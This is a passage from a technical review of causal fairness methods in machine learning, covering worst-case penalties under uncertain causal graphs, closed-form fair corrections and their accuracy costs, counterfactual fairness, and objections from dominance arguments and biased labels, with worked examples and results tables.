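The worst-case penalty lowers unfairness by about 40% compared with no penalty. It beats the method of Zuo and colleagues by 0.018, about a tenth of the spread. Much of that spread probably comes from differences between the random models, so a model-by-model comparison would be more informative, but the paper gives only the averages.

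With 30 variables and the same noise, the paper's method has an error of 0.597, against 0.589 for the method of Zuo and colleagues, so the paper's claim that its method is better on both measures in all scenarios is not quite true. In three of the eight settings, the two methods differ in unfairness by only 0.001 or 0.002.

Raising C from 0 to 0.2 lowered the error and increased unfairness, as expected from a looser limit. Raising λ from 0 to 2 had the opposite effect.

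### Errors in the learned graph

A predictor that uses only variables S does not affect should have zero unfairness, but its unfairness in the table is 0.128. PC must therefore often misclassify variables that S affects.

Li and colleagues also measured how well their search finds the right adjustment sets, which are the sets of causes to hold fixed. Without background knowledge, recall was 0.265 and precision 0.438, so the search missed most of the right sets, and more than half of those it listed were wrong. Even when given half of the true arrows, the search reached only 0.400 recall and 0.742 precision.

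If the true set is missing, the maximum is no longer an upper bound on the true effect. Suppose PC's output wrongly shows income as a cause of disability. The list then contains only {I}, and a predictor based on income alone appears perfectly fair, although disability may lower income by one unit. The method therefore guards against the worst of the graphs in PC's output, which may not include the true one. More records would reduce such mistakes.

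Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, tries to make the learned graph more reliable by grouping variables into clusters, which requires fewer independence tests. The method also penalises the largest unfairness over the possible adjustment sets. In a linear test with 45 variables in 15 clusters, its average unfairness was 0.020, compared with 0.052 for Li and colleagues' method and 0.040 for Zuo and colleagues' method.

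Chikahara did not reproduce the advantage that Li and colleagues report for their worst-case method over the method of Zuo and colleagues. With 15 variables, both methods had an unfairness of 0.069, but the prediction error was 0.875 for Li and colleagues' method and 0.647 for Zuo and colleagues'.

### COMPAS, Adult and student records

The remaining experiments use three datasets, with the protected attribute in parentheses: COMPAS (race), Adult (sex) and OULAD, which covers students at the Open University (disability). Each cell gives the prediction error followed by the unfairness.

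| Dataset | No penalty | Zuo and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.256, 0.273 | 0.235, 0.190 | 0.219, 0.179 |
| Adult | 0.433, 0.506 | 0.413, 0.155 | 0.375, 0.171 |
| OULAD | 0.502, 0.088 | 0.499, 0.027 | 0.491, 0.024 |

On the Adult dataset, the worst-case method has a lower error than the method of Zuo and colleagues but is less fair.

COMPAS and Adult do not test the worst-case idea. Race and sex have no causes among the recorded attributes, and the method is given this as background knowledge. No undirected edge then touches S, so the empty set is the only possible set of causes and the maximum is taken over a single value. The total effect is the difference between the groups' average predictions, which the method of Zuo and colleagues can also identify. On these datasets, the two methods therefore differ only in how they estimate and penalise that effect.

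OULAD is the only one of the three datasets where taking the maximum over possible graphs can matter, because disability can have causes among the recorded variables. On OULAD, the methods differ by 0.008 in error and 0.003 in unfairness, which is smaller than the spreads of about 0.04 and 0.02.

The datasets are also only partly real. A partly directed graph was learned from each dataset, one of its possible graphs was picked at random as the truth, and linear equations were fitted to it. The "true" graph therefore comes from a learning algorithm's output and may be easier to recover than the real one.

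In all three datasets, the fair predictor has a lower error than the predictor without a penalty. A penalty can reduce error on new data by preventing overfitting, but it cannot reduce error on the training data if both predictors have the same form and the unpenalised one is fully optimised. Each dataset was divided into 100 batches, which leaves about 62 records per batch for COMPAS and 490 for Adult, so overfitting is a likely explanation. Poor optimisation of the unpenalised predictor is another.

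Later experiments did not find this gain. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports 78.7% accuracy on Adult without a penalty and 77.0% with the method of Li and colleagues. On COMPAS, the figures are 68.3% and 66.5%. Chikahara found an area under the curve on Adult of 0.874 without a penalty and 0.764 with the worst-case method.

### Post-processing when the graph is uncertain

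Su and colleagues also propose a method of their own, which is closer to the original min-max proposal because it learns a post-processing mapping. It extends the closed-form bounds of Wu, Zhang and Wu to partly directed graphs as follows:

1. Use independence tests around S to sort the attributes into those that S certainly affects, possibly affects or certainly does not affect.
2. For each profile, list every combination of the possibly affected attributes that S might really affect. Three such attributes give eight combinations.
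3. For each combination, compute the closed-form bounds.
4. Choose the mapping as Wu, Zhang and Wu do, but keep the bounds for every combination within a tolerance C.

In a synthetic test with four groups, the bounds contained every true effect and were between 0.25 and 0.30 wide. With C = 0.05, post-processing reduced unfairness on Adult from 0.193 to 0.043 and accuracy from 78.7% to 75.3%. On COMPAS, unfairness fell from 0.232 to 0.048 and accuracy from 68.3% to 65.2%. With between 20% and 60% of the graph deliberately corrupted, the method deteriorated less than that of Zuo and colleagues.

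The formula printed for identifiable effects appears to contain a mistake. It changes S but holds all other attributes fixed, so it measures only the direct effect. Under this formula, disability would have no effect on a predictor based on income alone, even if disability lowers income.

The method also treats every path as unfair. To handle path-specific effects, an owner could instead extend the linear program from the min-max problem, giving each candidate graph its own dual weights and pair of constraints while all the graphs share one mapping. The program would stay linear if it is linear for each graph separately, and its size would grow in proportion to the number of graphs. But the owner would have to list whole graphs, because the causes of S alone do not determine the paths between mediators.

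## What fairness costs in accuracy when the effect is known

A worst-case method lowers accuracy for two reasons. First, the most accurate predictor usually relies on some unfair influence, so removing that influence would lower accuracy even if the owner knew the true causal model. Second, an owner who doesn't know the true model also has to meet the fairness threshold in models that are false. In the career-break example, the error among women rises from 20% to 29% if the employer knows that the two potential histories are independent, and to 31.7% if the employer has to meet the threshold in every model. Fairness therefore accounts for 9 of the 11.7 percentage points.

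A mapping that meets the fairness threshold in every causal model that fits the data also meets it in any one of them. The worst-case optimum therefore loses at least as much accuracy as the fair optimum for any single model. An owner who calculates the accuracy lost to fairness under a few candidate models thus has a lower limit on the worst-case optimum's loss. In several settings, the loss for a single model has a simple formula.

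### The cheapest correction for an average effect

Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, derive the most accurate predictor whose average unfair effect is zero. They assume no hidden confounders and no recanting witness, so the effect is identifiable.

Let f0 be the unconstrained predictor with the lowest squared error, and θ its unfair effect. The effect of any predictor f is a weighted average of its outputs:

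effect(f) = average of D × f.

The weight D depends on a person's attributes but not on f. If every path is unfair and x stands for a person's background, D is 1/P(S = 1 | x) for people with S = 1 and −1/P(S = 0 | x) for people with S = 0.

Using f instead of f0 raises the expected squared error by the average of (f − f0)². The Lagrangian adds the effect to this, multiplied by an unknown number λ:

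average of (f − f0)² + λ × average of D × f.

The solution takes three steps:

1. Set the derivative to zero for each person. This gives 2(f − f0) + λD = 0, so f = f0 − λD/2.
2. Compute the effect of this predictor, which is θ − λσ²/2, where σ² is the average of D².
3. Choose λ = 2θ/σ², which makes the effect zero.

The fair predictor is therefore

f* = f0 − θ × D/σ²,

and the price of fairness is θ²/σ². If the owner tolerates an effect of τ, θ − τ replaces θ in both formulas. Halving the effect then costs only a quarter as much as removing it. In the career-break example, by contrast, each point of tolerance saved the same amount of error, because the 0–1 loss is linear.

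For yes-or-no outcomes, Nabi and Benkeser also solve the problem with logarithmic loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. This adds a factor of f*(1 − f*) to the correction, so predictions near 0 or 1 move less. Since f* appears on both sides of the formula, they solve a quadratic equation for each λ and search for the λ that makes the effect zero.

The formula can be used for post-processing because it only adds a correction to the base prediction. It needs the protected attribute and estimates of how S and the mediators are distributed, but no true outcomes. A bank without its own repayment records could therefore use it to adjust a licensed score, which it could not do with the mapping of Wu, Zhang and Wu.

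The correction can make an inaccurate base predictor fair, but only if θ is the effect on the predictor's outputs rather than on the real outcomes. Nabi and Benkeser deliberately used a wrong model for the outcome in simulations with a true effect of about 0.96. Two estimators of θ based on the predictor's outputs still brought the effect close to zero in large samples, while one based on the real outcomes did not. None of the corrected predictors reached the lowest possible error.

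### Who receives the correction

In one of Nabi and Benkeser's examples, a background attribute x is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and people with a high x are more likely to have S = 1. The best prediction is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.75S, so θ is 0.75. The formula gives σ² = 5.63 and an increase in prediction error of 0.10. The table shows the corrected predictions.

| x | Share with S = 1 | S = 0, before and after | S = 1, before and after | Effect left at this x |
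|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.10, 0.25 | 0.85, −0.27 | −0.52 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50, 0.77 | 1.25, 0.98 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.90, 2.02 | 1.65, 1.50 | −0.52 |

The largest corrections go to people who are rare for their background, such as those with S = 1 and x = −2. Changing their predictions shifts the estimated effect a lot but adds little to the total error, because there are few of them. Nabi and Benkeser point out that some groups therefore receive most of the correction, and suggest considering constraints that apply at each level of the background attributes.

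Their concern is justified here, because the corrected predictor is fair only on average. It still favours S = 1 for the 60% of people with x between −1.2 and 1.2, and it favours S = 0 for everyone else. Removing the effect at every x costs very little more:

| Predictor | Added squared error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the prediction for S = 0 | 0.281 | Zero at every x |
| The same prediction plus 0.375 | 0.141 | Zero at every x |
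| Average of both predictions, weighted by the group shares at x | 0.107 | Zero at every x |
| Nabi and Benkeser's optimum | 0.100 | Zero on average only |

Ignoring S in the simplest way loses almost three times as much accuracy as necessary, partly because it lowers predictions overall. The weighted average loses only 0.007 more than the optimum and treats nobody differently because of S.

Mediators on permitted paths change how much correction different people receive. For people with S = 1, D also includes a factor equal to the probability of their mediator value under S = 0 divided by its probability under S = 1. Someone with S = 1 whose mediator value is typical of the S = 0 group therefore gets a larger correction. In an example with a binary mediator, this factor at x = 2 is about 4.4 for one mediator value and 1.0 for the other.

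### The minimum price of counterfactual fairness

In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) calculate the smallest loss of accuracy with which any method can achieve counterfactual fairness. They assume that a person's unobserved characteristics u are independent of S and that the observed attributes and S together determine u. Each person then has exactly one counterfactual record.

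The best fair predictor averages the unconstrained predictions for the actual and the counterfactual record, weighted by the sizes of the two groups. Under squared error it costs

p(1 − p) × average of gap(u)²,

where p is the share of people with S = 1 and gap(u) is the difference between the groups' average outcomes among people with the same u. Under logarithmic loss, the price is the mutual information between S and the outcome given u, which measures how much S helps to predict the outcome once u is known.

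Suppose the gap is 2 grade points at every u. The loss in accuracy is 1 if the groups are equal in size, and only 0.36 if the minority makes up 10% of people. But in the second case the minority's predictions move by 1.8 points and the majority's by only 0.2, so a small average loss can still mean a large change for a few people.

If the counterfactual records are only estimates, some unfairness remains. When each estimate is within ε of the truth and the predictor changes by at most L per unit of its inputs, the remaining effect is at most Lε. Zhou and colleagues also found that a base predictor trained only on real records can perform badly on the estimated ones, so they add the estimated records to the training data, each labelled with the outcome of the real person it came from.

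In synthetic tests with the true counterfactuals, their predictor had the lowest error among the perfectly fair methods. On semi-synthetic law school data, the version trained on added records had lower error and less unfairness than two earlier methods.

### Equal score distributions at each ability level

Generali Lince and colleagues' post-processor does not need a unique counterfactual record, because the hypothetical boy shares only the girl's ability. Their definition redraws all other influences for both of them, so counterfactual fairness requires girls and boys of equal ability to have the same distribution of scores.

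Equalising the distributions while moving the predictions as little as possible is an optimal transport problem. When the predictions are single numbers and the error is squared, the best solution preserves the order of people within each group, so the method averages the predictions at the same rank in each group. If the base predictor is optimal, the added squared error is at most the predictor's original unfairness, defined as the average squared distance that its predictions have to move.

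A school may prefer to remove only part of the unfairness. Generali Lince and colleagues show that the best compromise is a mixture of the original and fair predictions. An equal mixture removes three quarters of the unfairness, with a quarter of the accuracy loss that removing all of it would cause. This matches the pattern in Nabi and Benkeser's formula, since unfairness here is a squared distance.

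Ability is continuous, so the method divides it into L intervals. Wide intervals mix students of different ability, which leaves unfairness of order 1/L. Narrow intervals contain fewer students, which raises the estimation error to order √(L/n), where n is the number of records. The two terms are of the same order when L is proportional to n^(1/3), which explains the n^(−1/3) guarantee, apart from a logarithmic factor. With two groups, 20,000 records and a smoothness constant of 1, the paper's rule gives 19 intervals.

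The guarantee is too loose to certify a real predictor. With a million records, scores between −1 and 1, and the same constant, it limits unfairness to at most 1.35, but unfairness can never exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would take about four billion records.

Experiments are therefore a better guide. Generali Lince and colleagues predict first-year grades at US law schools and equalise the scores of Black and White students. They compare their method with one that predicts from ability alone and one that equalises the groups' overall score distributions. Error is root mean squared error, and a value of 1 in the table matches the base predictor.

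| How ability was estimated | Method | Error | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Ability alone | 1.086 | 0.002 |
| Structural causal model | Equal distributions overall | 1.052 | 0.088 |
| Structural causal model | Equal distributions at each ability | 1.054 | 0.009 |
| Neural network | Ability alone | 1.003 | 0.400 |
| Neural network | Equal distributions overall | 1.024 | 16.600 |
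| Neural network | Equal distributions at each ability | 1.002 | 0.200 |

With the structural model, the method removes 99% of the measured unfairness and raises the error by 5%. With the neural network, it appears to achieve fairness with almost no loss of accuracy, but the gap between the two groups' overall score distributions fell only to 77% of its original size. If ability is independent of race, as the method assumes, equalising the groups' scores at each ability level should also remove the overall gap. The network's estimate of ability therefore probably differs by race, and the unfairness measure cannot detect this because it relies on the same estimate.

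On synthetic data, the method's error is 101 times that of the base predictor. The ratio is this large because ability raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in the other. The base predictor uses these opposite effects and is almost exact, with an error of about 0.006, but any fair predictor must ignore them. The ideal fair predictor has an error of about 0.58, so the method is close to the optimum. Predicting from ability alone gives an error 111 times that of the base predictor.

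The method loses no accuracy to uncertainty about the effect, because its assumptions determine the effect. It takes ability as known, and its fresh draws make actual and hypothetical coursework independent among students of equal ability. This independence matches the assumption of independent potential histories in the career-break example. Someone who thinks a student would have had the same bad luck in the hypothetical world would still need bounds.

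### The price of each path

To decide which paths to correct, an owner needs to know how much each correction reduces accuracy. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, remove the direct, indirect and spurious effects one at a time and record how much the loss rises after each removal. The rise for each effect depends on the order of removal, so they average it over all six orders. This average is the effect's Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a total among its contributors.

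A simplified version of their linear example shows why the order matters. Let S be 0 or 1 with equal probability, W = S + noise and Y = S + W + noise, with a variance of 1 for the noise in W. Removing the direct effect costs 0.25 if it comes first and 0.75 if it comes second. For the indirect effect, the costs are 1.25 and 1.75. The averages are 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to the total of 2. (These figures allow the predictor an intercept. The paper's version has none, which doubles the cost of removing the direct effect first.)

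Counterfactual fairness would increase the error by only 1 in this example. The best counterfactually fair predictor uses W − S, whose direct effect of −1 cancels its indirect effect of +1. The insurer who corrected for one race's preference for red cars also used a direct effect to cancel an indirect one. If the effect along each path is considered unfair on its own, the predictor can't rely on this cancellation, and the error increases by 2 instead.

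Plečko and Bareinboim trained neural networks with these constraints on three real datasets. The table gives the results for two of them, with the loss as a percentage of the area under the curve.

| Data and attribute | Effect removed | Loss | Reduction in the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | Direct | Negligible | – |
| COMPAS, race | Indirect | 12% | 5 points |
| COMPAS, race | Spurious | 6% | 3 points |
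| Credit default, sex | Direct or spurious | Not distinguishable from zero | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Credit default, sex | Indirect | 5% | 1.5 points |

Random scores have an area under the ROC curve of 0.5, so the combined loss of about 18% on COMPAS is a large part of what a predictor can gain over them. On US census data about salaries, removing the direct effect of sex reduced the gap most for each unit of lost accuracy. These comparisons matter in US law, where an employer can defend a practice with unequal results as a business necessity if no less discriminatory practice is equally useful.

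Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that causal fairness and accuracy are almost always in conflict. Some earlier studies found little or no conflict, but they often used other definitions of fairness. For example, a perfect predictor has equal error rates across groups, but it violates causal fairness if the true outcomes depend on S along an unfair path.

Their definition also requires effects along permitted paths to be the same size in the predictions as in the real outcomes. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) extends both requirements to continuous attributes such as age. The prediction's rate of change with age must be zero along forbidden paths and match that of the real outcome along permitted ones. For some models, no predictor satisfies both requirements, so the owner must choose a compromise.

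### The dominance objection

Lower accuracy may be acceptable if fairness helps a disadvantaged group. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue that causally fair decisions often do not help such a group. In their main example, a college with a fixed number of places wants more graduates and more students from an underrepresented group. They prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, some other policy achieves more of both than any causally fair policy.

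A lottery for college places is causally fair, but the college could get more graduates by keeping each group's number of places the same and giving them to the applicants in that group who are most likely to graduate. It could then move a few places to the underrepresented group and still have more graduates than under the lottery.

In general, a policy that cannot be improved on both goals has a separate threshold for each group and admits the applicants above it. The number of places and the fairness condition for one set of applicants already determine these thresholds, so the fairness condition for another set would hold only by coincidence.

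The theorem has three main assumptions:

- All decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank them within each group. They may differ in how much they value diversity.
- Applicants' expected value to the college varies continuously, so that no large number of them have exactly the same value.
- The policy must have zero unfair effect within at least two categories of applicants, not just on average over everyone.

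In a simulation with 100,000 college applicants, race affected test scores through educational opportunity, and this effect counted as unfair. The college saw only each applicant's race and test score. The best causally fair policy was to admit everyone with the same probability.

To see why, take the applicants with the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance over the scores they might have had as members of the other group. If any score is possible, every score in the other group must give this highest chance, since otherwise the average would be lower. The remaining applicants' chances must also equal an average over the other group's scores, so they are the same too. If the college also considered age, which race does not affect, it could admit by age but still not by test score.

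This is the same collapse as in the method of Wu, Zhang and Wu, where the mediators lost all influence at τ = 0 if the profile included them. It occurs even when the causal model is known, so the fairness constraint alone can remove all the accuracy there is to lose, before uncertainty about the model removes any. When τ is above zero, both can reduce accuracy. Suppose half of each group has a high score, the college ignores race, and τ is 5 percentage points. If actual and counterfactual scores are independent, the admission rates for high and low scorers may differ by 10 points. If the relationship between the two scores is unknown, every high scorer might have scored low in the other group, so the rates may differ by only 5 points.

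### Replies to the objection

Several of the theorem's conditions can fail in practice. A fairness threshold above zero permits any efficient policy whose effect lies below it. Many binary attributes, like those in most of the examples so far, violate the continuity assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that many more policies can then be efficient.

The collapse into a lottery is also avoidable. If race changes everyone's test score by the same constant, a college can set the two thresholds apart by that constant and satisfy the fairness condition exactly. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such constant effects are rare. The proof of the collapse does not apply if the factual condition leaves out some attributes, such as the test score, but even then the policy is usually worse on both goals than some alternative.

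Another reply is that the alternative policy generally uses different thresholds for different groups, so two applicants with the same test score can receive different decisions because of race. The law may forbid a college to do this, or the college may regard it as direct discrimination. If the law forbids the alternative, the fair policy is not a mistake just because the alternative is better.

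The theorem also covers only people who judge a policy by who gets in and who graduates. It does not cover someone who thinks it wrong to reject an applicant because of race, whatever the overall results. Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend stating goals such as diversity directly and choosing the policy with the best expected consequences. They accept that this is hard in practice, because the college must estimate the effects of its decisions and find out what people value.

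### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All these accuracy losses are measured against recorded outcomes, which may themselves be unfair. Generali Lince and colleagues assume that both coursework and later grades reflect systemic bias, yet they measure error against the recorded grades. Likewise, the fair predictor on Adult is eight points less accurate at predicting people's incomes, which discrimination may have influenced.

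Suppose teachers give girls 2 points fewer than boys for work of equal quality, and the two groups are the same size. The table compares three predictors with access to each student's ability.

| Points subtracted from girls / boys | Added squared error, recorded grades | Added squared error, true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 / 0 (most accurate on the records) | 0 | 2 |
| 1 / 1 (best counterfactually fair predictor) | 1 | 1 |
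| 0 / 0 (no bias) | 2 | 0 |

The formula of Zhou and colleagues gives a loss of accuracy of 1 for fairness, but the fair predictor is closer to the truth than the one it replaces. Accuracy on the records ranks the three predictors in the reverse order of their closeness to the truth.

If girls' work really is 2 points worse, for example because they received less teaching, the loss of accuracy is real, though a school may still decide to accept it. The same grades and abilities fit both explanations, so we cannot tell from the records which is right. Other teachers could mark a sample of the work without knowing the students' sex, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

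Biased labels only partly weaken the dominance objection. A policy that produces more recorded successes may not produce more real ones, so a comparison based on biased records can be misleading. But the theorem holds for almost every distribution of outcomes, so even with perfect labels, some other policy would usually do better on both goals than the causally fair one. That policy might not be the one that looks best in the biased records.
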